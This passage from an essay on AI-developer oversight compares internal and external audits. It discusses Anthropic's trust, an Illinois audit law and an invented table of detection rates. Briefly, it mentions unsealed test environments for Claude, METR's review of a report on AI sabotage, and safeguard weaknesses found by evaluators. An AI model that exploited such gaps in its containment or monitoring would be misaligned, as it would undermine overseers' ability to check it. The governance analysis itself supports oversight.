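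Yoshino and Lemos are less impressed by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees serve only one-year terms, its governing agreement is not public, and shareholders can override it in ways that outsiders understand poorly.

All these arrangements are voluntary, but in Illinois, SB 315 will require the developers it covers to be audited from 2028. The value of a compulsory audit still depends on who chooses and pays the auditors, what they can see, and who controls the published version of their report. If the developer decided all of these, the law would guarantee a report but not much scrutiny.

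### Inside and outside checks together

Internal auditors see more of the company and stay longer than external auditors. External auditors can lose a contract, but they don't depend on the people they examine for promotion. The two groups can also check each other, since external auditors can tell the board if its internal auditors avoid a subject, and internal auditors can tell it if management gave the external auditors cleaned-up records.

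How much outside auditors add depends on whether they look in different places from internal auditors. As an invented example, suppose 30% of serious problems lie in areas missing from the company's audit list. In the listed areas, internal auditors find 60% of the problems and outside auditors independently find 50%.

| Arrangement | Share of serious problems that somebody finds |
|---|---|
| Internal audit alone | 42% |
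| Both, with outsiders confined to the company's list | 56% |
| Both, with outsiders free to look elsewhere and equally successful there | 71% |
| Both confined to the list, each half as successful because it relies on the other | 33% |

In the last row, the two checks together find less than internal audit would alone, but the directors would probably feel safer because they receive two reports.

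Something like this has already happened, when Anthropic and Irregular both failed to make sure Claude's test environments were sealed. Outside reviewers also rely on insiders whenever they work from a company's written answers, as METR largely did in its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage. An internal auditor might cite METR's review as evidence that the report was sound, although much of METR's evidence came from Anthropic.

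The two groups can reduce this risk by dividing the work explicitly. Each group should list in its report the facts it accepted from others without testing. Outsiders should choose a few internal tests to repeat, and examine at least one area that isn't on the company's list. Internal auditors are better placed to confirm repairs because they stay after the outsiders leave. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses METR and Redwood found that affect its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified this. An internal audit team could test the fixes and send the results to the board committee and both evaluators.
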